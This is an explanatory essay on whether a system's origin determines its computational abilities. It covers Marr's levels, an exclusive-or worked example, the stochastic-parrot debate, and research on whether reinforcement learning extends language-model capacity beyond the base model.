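# Does how a system came about determine what it can compute? Training, evolution, and the hardware-software distinction

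## What the question asks

The origin of a computing system is the process that produced its present structure. A pocket calculator's structure comes from design, a language model's mostly from training, and a human brain's from natural selection followed by years of learning. A system's mechanism is the set of parts and operations that now turn its input into output. People often reason from origin to ability. Some argue that a chatbot can only imitate text because it learned by predicting text, or that brains can do things no trained network could because they evolved to keep bodies alive. Others argue that a program must lack something because it is only software, while a brain is living tissue that rewires itself. Whether these inferences hold is partly a mathematical question and partly a philosophical one, and much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "can" to make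 at least three different claims.

### Networks, weights and training

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network consists of small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a single output. The architecture fixes the number of units, their arrangement in layers and the connections between them, but it computes a definite function from inputs to outputs only when combined with a full set of weights. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most large language models use the transformer architecture, in which a step called attention lets the computation at each position in a text draw on other positions.

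Engineers set the 405 billion numbers by gradient descent rather than by hand, starting from random values. They run the network on an example, measure the error in its output, calculate which direction of small change to each weight would have reduced the error, change all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeat. In next-token prediction, the example is a stretch of real text, and the error is large when the network gave low probability to the token that actually came next. The task includes completing statements of mathematical fact, such as Jurafsky and Martin's example "The square root of 4 is". To give high probability to "2", a network must be able to produce it from memory or by arithmetic, and the error measure does not distinguish between them.

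A network that has gone through only this stage is a base model. It continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model further. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, they first continue token prediction on a collection of instructions and good responses, then adjust the model towards responses that human or automated judges preferred. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earned a reward, on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. So "trained to predict text" describes only part of how a current chatbot came about. The model still outputs probabilities over next tokens at every stage, and this output format is easily mistaken for evidence of what the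 training rewarded.

After training stops, users can still improve a model's performance by putting examples or information in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, and its effects last only until the conversation ends.

### Marr's three levels

A standard scheme for describing what an information-processing system does comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) considered what it takes to understand a supermarket cash register.

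One has to know what problem the register solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. One also has to know the procedure, including how numbers are written, which is usually to add Arabic numerals from the right with a carry. Finally, one has to know the physical realisation, since a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the transistors in the register. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses program that ran on a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set.

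Marr thought these levels constrain one another only loosely, since there is a wide choice of procedures for any problem and of hardware for any procedure. Hardware still has some influence. Connections are easy to add in a brain because they grow individually and in three dimensions, and this favours procedures that do many things at once, whereas the circuits of his day favoured doing things one after another.

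None of Marr's questions concerns how the device came to be. Even his "why" question is only about whether addition suits the job, and the answer would be the same whether an engineer designed the cash register or it came together by chance. Anyone who argues from a system's origin to its abilities therefore has to say which level the origin is supposed to affect. Kelly makes this point about language models in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. Kelly argues that calling them pattern matchers accurately describes the pressure that training applied but not the resulting procedure, much as "gravity acting on water" is true of a river without explaining the shape of its drainage system. Kelly takes next-token prediction to be the problem that these systems solve. That seems right for a base model, but it is less clear after reinforcement learning, when the probabilities are no longer estimates of what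 a human author would have written next.

People tend to skip the middle level, the procedure. In *Thirty years after Marr's vision*, Peebles and Cooper (2015) found that some cognitive scientists explained behaviour directly from neurons, and others directly from the problem to be solved. In popular arguments about AI, people do something similar when they judge a system's abilities directly from its training objective or its silicon.

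### Three senses of "can compute"

A task is *expressible* by an architecture if some setting of the weights makes the network perform it, regardless of how that setting is obtained. A task is *learnable* by a given training process if that process reaches such a setting with feasible data, time and numerical precision. A trained system *computes the task now* if its current weights are such a setting.

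Any task that a process can learn, or that a system computes now, is expressible. But an expressible task need not be learnable, and the system need not compute it now. Neither learnability nor current computation implies the other. A task may be learnable by a process that nobody has yet run, and a network may perform a task because someone typed in weights that no known training process would have reached.

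Researchers who study transformers rely on the same distinction. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) say a transformer can express a function if suitable parameter settings exist, and they treat whether training reaches those settings as a separate question. Their central example is parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Transformers can represent parity but in practice fail to learn it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says that studying whether such settings exist is useful because it identifies limits that no better data or optimisation could remove.

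A failed training run does not by itself show what kind of limit caused it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) lists several possible causes. The network may be so large that it fits the training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. The error may vary so irregularly with the weights that gradient descent never finds the best setting. Or the task may be impossible with any setting of the weights. Only the last is a limit on the architecture, and establishing it requires a proof.

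### A worked example: exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A threshold unit is about the simplest device that might compute it. The unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose the unit has weights *a* and *b* and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least *t*. It must not fire on (0, 0), so *t* > 0. It must fire on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so *a* ≥ *t* and *b* ≥ *t*. But then *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t* > *t*, so the unit also fires on (1, 1), where it should not. No choice of the three numbers avoids this, so neither more training data nor more evolution would help. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the result in 1969. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain it geometrically.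 A single unit divides the plane of inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Adding two hidden units between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. The first, *h*1, fires if *x*1 + *x*2 ≥ 0.5, which means at least one input is on. The second, *h*2, fires if *x*1 + *x*2 ≥ 1.5, which means both are on. The output fires if *h*1 − *h*2 ≥ 0.5, which means exactly one input is on.

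| *x*1 | *x*2 | *x*1 + *x*2 | *h*1 | *h*2 | *h*1 − *h*2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table is correct for these weights and thresholds no matter where they came from. A person could write them in by hand, as Jurafsky and Martin do for a similar network. Gradient descent could also supply them, but a threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, which leaves no slope to follow, so the trainer would use smooth S-shaped units and put the thresholds back once the curves had become steep enough. Mutation and selection could supply them if someone repeatedly made many copies of the network, altered the numbers at random, and kept the copies that got most of the four cases right. They could even come about by chance. If the six weights stay as they are and someone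 draws each of the three thresholds at random between 0 and 2, the network computes exclusive-or whenever the threshold of *h*1 lands between 0 and 1, that of *h*2 between 1 and 2, and that of the output between 0 and 1, which happens in one draw out of eight.

The same architecture can also compute the same function in a different way. Let *h*1 fire if *x*1 − *x*2 ≥ 0.5, let *h*2 fire if *x*2 − *x*1 ≥ 0.5, and let the output fire if *h*1 + *h*2 ≥ 0.5. Here *h*1 detects the first input without the second, and *h*2 detects the second without the first, so the network does no counting. In Marr's terms, it solves the same problem with a different procedure. Two systems with different origins could therefore have the same ability but different mechanisms, and comparing their inputs and outputs would not reveal the difference.

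In the history of the example, researchers became able to train a two-layer network to do much more between 1969 and 1986, although what such a network could express did not change. According to *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, multi-layer solutions existed in 1969 but nobody could find them automatically. That claim is slightly too strong for a network this small, since random guessing works, but guessing becomes hopeless as the number of weights grows. Paul Werbos described backpropagation, which works out each weight's share of the error layer by layer, in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Almost nobody noticed until Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the method in 1986.

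### What "origin determines capacity" could mean

If capacity means what an architecture can express, the claim that a system's origin determines its capacity is false by definition once the architecture is fixed. Capacity in this sense covers every possible setting of the parameters, however it came about. Origin matters only earlier, when some process produces the architecture. For example, a process that built only single threshold units would never produce a system that can compute exclusive-or.

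If capacity means what a system can learn, the claim is again true more or less by definition, since a task is learnable only by some process. The substantive questions are about particular cases, such as whether next-token prediction on human text, with the data and computing power that exist, leads to weights that can carry out a long proof. Answering them requires theorems and experiments, and the answers might well differ between prediction, reinforcement learning and natural selection.

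If capacity means what this system computes now, the claim could mean several things. It could be about causes, and hardly anyone would dispute that different training would have left different weights. A much stronger reading is that two systems with identical mechanisms could differ in what they compute because their pasts differ. This looks very hard to defend for the exclusive-or network, because the weights and thresholds already fix every row of the table. It is more plausible as a claim about what a system's internal states mean. On a third reading, origin is only evidence of what a system computes. Nobody can look at 405 billion weights and see what they compute, so the training history is one of the few clues available.

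In everyday arguments, people tend to switch between these readings without saying so. In "It was only trained to predict text, so it cannot reason," the first clause is about the system's origin, and the second is normally about the present system. The inference needs a premise about learnability, that this kind of training does not produce weights that can reason. That premise could be true, but people seldom state it, and it needs its own support.

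These readings have led to three views. The first is that training limits what a system can do, so a text predictor remains a text predictor in some important respect. The second is that only the present mechanism matters. The third is that history matters for what internal states mean, and as evidence about systems that nobody can fully inspect. Their supporters disagree on four points: how much training can find of what an architecture can express; whether learning and evolution build different mechanisms; whether it matters that a program can move between machines while a brain rewires itself as it learns; and whether a system with fixed weights can do what one that keeps learning can do.

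## The case that training limits what a system can do

Many people believe that a system trained to predict text can never do more than predict text. Some argue this from the nature of meaning, without examining any particular model, so their argument would apply to every future model if it were sound. Others measure what trained models get wrong, or what further training adds, and find traces of text prediction in the results. These findings apply only to the models tested.

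### The argument from principle

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it has never learned what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

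The argument has three premises: meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate; the training data contain only the words; and no learner, however clever, can recover a relation from examples that show only one side of it. The conclusion is that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". This is an unusually strong claim about what can be learned. The octopus in the thought experiment is brilliant so that nobody can object that a better architecture or more computing power would solve the problem.

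Bender and Koller also use the bear example to predict behaviour, and that prediction now looks wrong, because current chatbots give sensible advice in response to such a message. People have written a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence, and the relations among those descriptions seem to contain more of what A needs than the story allows for. Bender and Koller could defend their claim about meaning by replying that the advice means something only to A, but they would still be giving up their claim about what the system can do.

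Their argument also applies only to training on form alone. Another of their examples is a model that learns from Java source code without seeing what the programs output. A developer who runs a model's programs and rewards the ones that pass their tests supplies the kind of evidence that the Java model lacks. So the second premise holds for a base model trained purely on text, but is doubtful for a chatbot that has since gone through reinforcement learning.

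The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Most of the paper is about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training data. The phrase appears in its warning against taking fluent text as a sign of understanding. According to the paper, a language model stitches together sequences of words based on how such sequences combined in its training data, without reference to meaning, and the human reader makes sense of the result.

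Tyler Austin Harper stated the conclusion more bluntly in The Atlantic in June 2025. He wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". His reason was that they produce text by statistically guessing which word is likely to come next.

In the step from that reason to the word "cannot", "trained to predict text" becomes "can only predict text". A language model outputs next-word probabilities whatever its abilities, and one that proved theorems would do so by giving high probability to the next word of a correct proof. "Can only predict text" therefore expresses a limit only if it means something narrower, such as that the model relies solely on surface regularities of text. That narrower claim doesn't follow from the training objective or the output format, and critics say the argument confuses levels of description. Bender and Koller's third premise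 would supply the missing step for meaning, but whether a proof or a working program requires meaning in their sense is a separate question.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text records only a small part of what a child learns about the physical world by looking and acting, and that a system needs a model of the world in which it can try out actions before taking them. He also argues that errors build up as a model writes one token after another, which is a criticism of the next-token objective itself. He proposes training systems on video and other sensory data to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen next. He therefore accepts learning by prediction but thinks words are the wrong thing to predict. His claim is easier to test than Bender and Koller's, since a model trained only on text that planned well in unfamiliar physical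 situations would be strong evidence against it.

### Getting the language right and using it

A more cautious version of the limit comes from cognitive science. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right, which includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation.

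Formal and functional competence are largely separate in the human brain. In scanning studies, the brain's language network responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. Since the two competences are separable in people, training on text might well produce one without the other. Mahowald and colleagues found roughly this pattern in language models, with near-human formal competence in English and patchy functional competence. They add that more training data greatly improved formal competence but improved functional competence less consistently, which led developers to turn to other kinds of training and to external tools.

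They leave open whether functional competence is within reach. People put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into writing that a text predictor picks up many nonlinguistic abilities. They think the limit depends on how much information text contains and on the mechanisms a model uses to exploit it, and both are open questions. Their verdict of "patchy" applies to the models of early 2024. The brain evidence shows that the two competences can separate, which doesn't rule out one training process producing both.

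### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derives testable predictions from how language models are trained. It identifies the problem that shaped a system and uses it to predict which tasks the system should do well or badly. The approach comes partly from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds and find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected the models' accuracy to depend on how common the task is and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

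One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. The reason to expect errors anyway comes from Bayes' rule, by which the best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how likely the output is as ordinary text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output except the right one, and the second would make no difference. A model that knows the cipher imperfectly has several candidates left and will lean towards the most natural-sounding one. GPT-4 made errors of this kind. Given a coded version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

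To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site as likely outputs. They made less likely ones by swapping in odd words of the same length, and very unlikely ones by shuffling the result, which gave strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When each letter had been shifted 13 places, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% and 53% right. The models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. For example, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much better at decoding a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, than a shift of 2.

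As McCoy and colleagues say, these are findings about reliability. They claim that some inputs are harder for language models than others, not that models can't handle them, and they used plain prompts even though they knew that asking for step-by-step working would raise the scores. Nobody could guess a shuffled sentence about a jungle of dogs from the statistics of English, so a model that decodes even 13% of these strings exactly must be doing something with the letters. The experiment therefore shows both that training on text biases the results and that the model does more than produce likely text.

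OpenAI's o1 offered a further test because OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason through problems in a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes and reads back before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that the preview version decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The model also wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was improbable. The difference in performance between common and rare tasks nearly vanished on the original tests but returned on harder ones. For instance, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

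McCoy and colleagues take this as support for their approach, since a system shaped by two kinds of training should show the effects of both. They suggest that the bias may enter while the model writes its chain of thought, because that also involves producing probable text. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had studied this using ciphers with all 25 possible shifts and five levels of output probability. Chain of thought helped considerably, but accuracy remained well short of perfect and still depended on output probability.

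GPT-4 and o1-preview are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model decodes ciphers. The comparative prediction could still hold, but testing it requires tasks that a model sometimes fails. On the acronym task, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, too close to the maximum to show a meaningful difference.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

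A defender of the limit might grant that o1 improved and still hold that reinforcement learning only brought out what text prediction had already put there. To test this, researchers need to separate how often a model succeeds from whether it can succeed at all, and the measure they mostly use is pass@k. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

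1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%. Its pass@1 on that problem is therefore 2%, while its pass@256 is about 99.4%. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for large *k* comes closer to measuring capacity.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems in one attempt, and training raises that chance to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Then pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%, while pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 60%.

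*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models with extra training did better when each had a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

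| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once in repeated attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A model that tries often enough can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. Most of these problems had at least one sound solution. They concluded that the abilities of the trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

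The evidence for the gain in reliability is strong, but the evidence for a fixed boundary is weaker. A language model gives almost every string some small probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve everything, and the measured boundary depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and would then count as beyond the model. The results also do not show that text prediction sets the limit. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained by distillation, meaning that it had learned from the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It beat its base model at every number of attempts. The architecture could therefore express the extra solutions, and because distillation is itself training on text, the model gained them through more text prediction, whereas reinforcement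 learning had not produced them.

### Why reward alone may not reach a new skill

The training method explains much of Yue and colleagues' result. In GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these models, a model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its score minus the group's average, or less likely if the difference is negative. When every attempt fails, all the scores and the average are zero, so nothing changes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that problems just out of a model's reach are the most likely to produce such groups.

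In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how rare a success can be before training misses it, using a world small enough to control completely. They trained tiny language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. A good player tries the key a few times and then switches. The researchers varied how often the training games showed the switch and then applied reinforcement learning. When the switch appeared in one of every 23 relevant decisions, 9 out of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and the switch became even rarer than before.

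That limit depended on the training budget. The expected number of groups containing at least one winning switch predicted success. About 10 such groups gave a run a one-in-ten chance of learning the skill, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine in ten. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues multiplied the budget by four or eight for the one-in-232 case, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The models also learned something more general than the moves that had earned rewards. In one run, a model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The threshold of 35 is specific to these small models and changes with the training recipe, so it should not be applied to a commercial chatbot. But the experiment does show that a skill can look unlearnable only because the training run was too short.

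Cai and colleagues got past the silent groups differently. In each of three rounds, they picked about 20 problems at or just beyond a model's reach, had a teacher write out solutions, trained the model briefly on those, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 on mathematics by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that the models' capacity grew, at least as far as 256 attempts can measure it. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, since the teacher supplied the first successes.

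*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model had a negligible chance of producing, if the reward is correct and frequent enough to guide the model along the way.

### Building new skills out of old ones

When a task has many steps, making a model more reliable at each step can give it new abilities. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. The chance of a complete solution is 0.6^20, about 1 in 27,000, and even 256 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of producing one. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to 90% per step, each attempt has a 12% chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the multiplicative barrier and argues that reinforcement learning overcomes it by improving skills the model already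 has. On this account, a model can gain the ability to solve new problems even if training only sharpened its existing skills.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when it could hardly do so before. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that the model could not guess what they did. One operation removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "balloon" becomes "balon". Another reverses the string, and applying both gives "nolab". They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that combined two operations, and tested it on combinations of operations left out of this stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-operation problems and from 1% to 15% on four-operation problems. When they instead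 fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the two-operation problems, which is next-token training, accuracy on three-operation problems never passed 2.6%.

Yuan and colleagues also applied Yue and colleagues' measure. On problems with one or two operations, the advantage from reinforcement learning shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On five-operation problems, the advantage grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw no new abilities because they used tasks on which the starting models already did well given enough attempts. This is about the best evidence available that reward can extend capacity. However, the first stage had trained the model only on single operations, and more than half its errors on three-operation problems came from ignoring the combination. Reinforcement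 learning may have partly undone a habit created by that first stage.

Other studies disagree about how much the model must already be able to do. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed on problems requiring two skills together, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training. But *Select and Improve* (2026) did use combined problems, chains of three to five calculations, and reinforcement learning helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Starting difficulty may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded success on two-part problems, which their model sometimes solved by itself. A model that has never chained two calculations will seldom complete three, so it has little success to learn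 from.

When models do learn to combine skills, the ability tends to extend to new combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models handled more numbers than they had practised with and built expressions with shapes they had not seen in training, though some lopsided ones remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained larger models on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains, but not whether they solved any chain that had previously been beyond them. *Compositional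 Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than practice on separate skills improved the combination.

### Longer training and different starting points

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, periodically resetting the reference copy that keeps a model from drifting too far during training. They reported gains in pass@k even on some tasks where the starting model had failed at every attempt, with the largest gains where it had been weakest. This is a result about capacity, but the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so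 it is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can add to a model trained on human text alone.

More steps are not enough by themselves, since pass@256 fell as training went on in Yue and colleagues' longest run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an engineering report, describes a team that cancelled a long training run after a similar finding. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the 10 that the starting model had failed. The report calls this result decisive for the team's own system but not a general theorem, and it notes that the team did not try the ProRL recipe. A difference of one problem in 30 is too small to show a loss of capacity.

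The stage at which reinforcement learning begins also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to models still partway through next-token training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the same models were first fine-tuned on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made them more reliable. But a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts would still fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time, so some of the apparent expansion may again be improved reliability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the dispute may have no single answer, because the effect of further training depends on the base model, including how often it already produces complete solutions.

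A few researchers have examined the models' internals instead of counting correct answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened existing internal features, but it also identified 13 features whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The researchers believe that training built these from scratch. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns only representations of arithmetic errors, while the second covers a wider set of features. An association near zero early in training also does not show whether a feature was absent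 from the base model or present but not yet used for reasoning.

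## The case that only the present mechanism counts

Training on text prediction and training on reward both shape a model by changing its weights. Supporters of the second view conclude that finding out what a system can do requires studying its present mechanism, and that knowing how it acquired that mechanism adds nothing. Identifying the mechanism takes much more work than making this formal argument.

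### The formal argument

Write *x* for the input, *A* for the architecture and *W* for the weights. The output of the network is then

*y* = *f*(*x*, *A*, *W*).

For a language model, *y* is a list of probabilities for the next token. A program picks one token from the list, usually with the help of random numbers. Those random numbers belong on the right-hand side too, as do any tools the model can use and any notes saved from earlier conversations. The training history *H* does not appear there. In terms of probability,

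P(*y* | *x*, *A*, *W*, *H*) = P(*y* | *x*, *A*, *W*),

so someone who already knows the input, the architecture and the weights learns nothing more about the output from the history. An engineer could copy the weights to a second computer and destroy every record of the training, and the copy would behave as the original did. The exclusive-or network is a small example, since its table came out the same whether a person, gradient descent or chance had supplied the numbers.

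This argument is very hard to fault, because the function *f* is what the computer actually runs. But it leaves open which weights a given process tends to produce, which is the quantity P(*W* | *A*, *H*). It also helps only a person who can tell what the weights do. Anyone else has to average over all the weights that the history might have led to:

P(*y* | *x*, *A*, *H*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *A*, *W*) × P(*W* | *A*, *H*),

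where the sum runs over the possible settings of *W*.

Suppose a network trained with one recipe has a 90% chance of learning to add and a 10% chance of only memorising its examples. A second recipe has the opposite odds. An observer who knows only which recipe was used should put the chance of a correct answer to an unfamiliar sum at roughly 90% for the first and 10% for the second. If she then examines the network and finds a procedure for adding, the recipe should no longer affect her estimate.

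The findings of McCoy and colleagues are consistent with this view. GPT-4's tendency to favor natural-sounding sentences was a property of its weights when it was tested. The researchers used its training history to work out where to look for this tendency, but someone who fully understood the weights could have found it without the history.

The equation also describes only outputs. Some philosophers think that a system's history fixes what its internal states mean, so two systems with the same outputs could still differ in what their states mean.

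### What "next-token predictor" describes

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people who call a language model a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with what that process built. He compared people and language models at four levels.

| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Natural selection for survival and reproduction | Companies designing a product for profit |
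| Learning process | Predicting the next piece of sensory data | Predicting the next token |
| What learning built | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | A model of the world, and methods for solving problems |
| Low-level workings | Ring-shaped patterns in cells that track location | Spiral-shaped patterns that track numbers |

Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but someone working on a sum is not thinking about reproduction. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy does so with a brain that selection shaped for having children. So a process can optimise for one thing and build a mechanism that does something else, and describing the process is then a poor way to describe the mechanism. Alexander also thinks that brains learn chiefly by predicting sensory input. That theory is disputed, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because the example of natural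 selection is enough.

The analogy blocks an inference, but it does not show that any particular language model reasons well, since optimising for prediction could also produce a set of shallow tricks. Alexander accepts that humans and AI systems will use different algorithms because they learned to predict different things. He also claims that both are doing ordinary thinking at the third level, which is an empirical claim that needs evidence from inside the models.

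Alexander was responding to readers of the journalist Kelsey Piper's article *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), which criticized Tyler Austin Harper's claim that language models write by guessing the next word. Piper's main point was that next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. She asked GPT-2, a small base model, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented details about a nameless politician. Current chatbots answer the question, which Piper attributes to their later training. They can also write deliberately improbable text on request.

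One commenter replied that Harper was right, arguing that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of training, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that the base model already contained nearly all the information in the finished model.

The commenter is right about the output format, but a model has that format whatever its abilities. The label fits even Piper's example of improbable text, since strange words are the probable continuation of a request for strange words. The claim about information is more substantive, and reinforcement learning experiments give it some support. The base model that Yue and colleagues tested could already solve most of a set of competition problems given enough attempts. This is evidence against Piper's statement that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages of training. Her comparison also mixes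 two causes, since GPT-2 is both far smaller and less trained than any current chatbot.

Piper also argues from origin. She replaces a short history of the model with a longer one, but still assumes that history reveals ability. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a similar argument about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to suit them. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its maker developed it to displace water and never reworked it for the new use, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still a water displacer. They compare chatbots to Play-Doh because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice.

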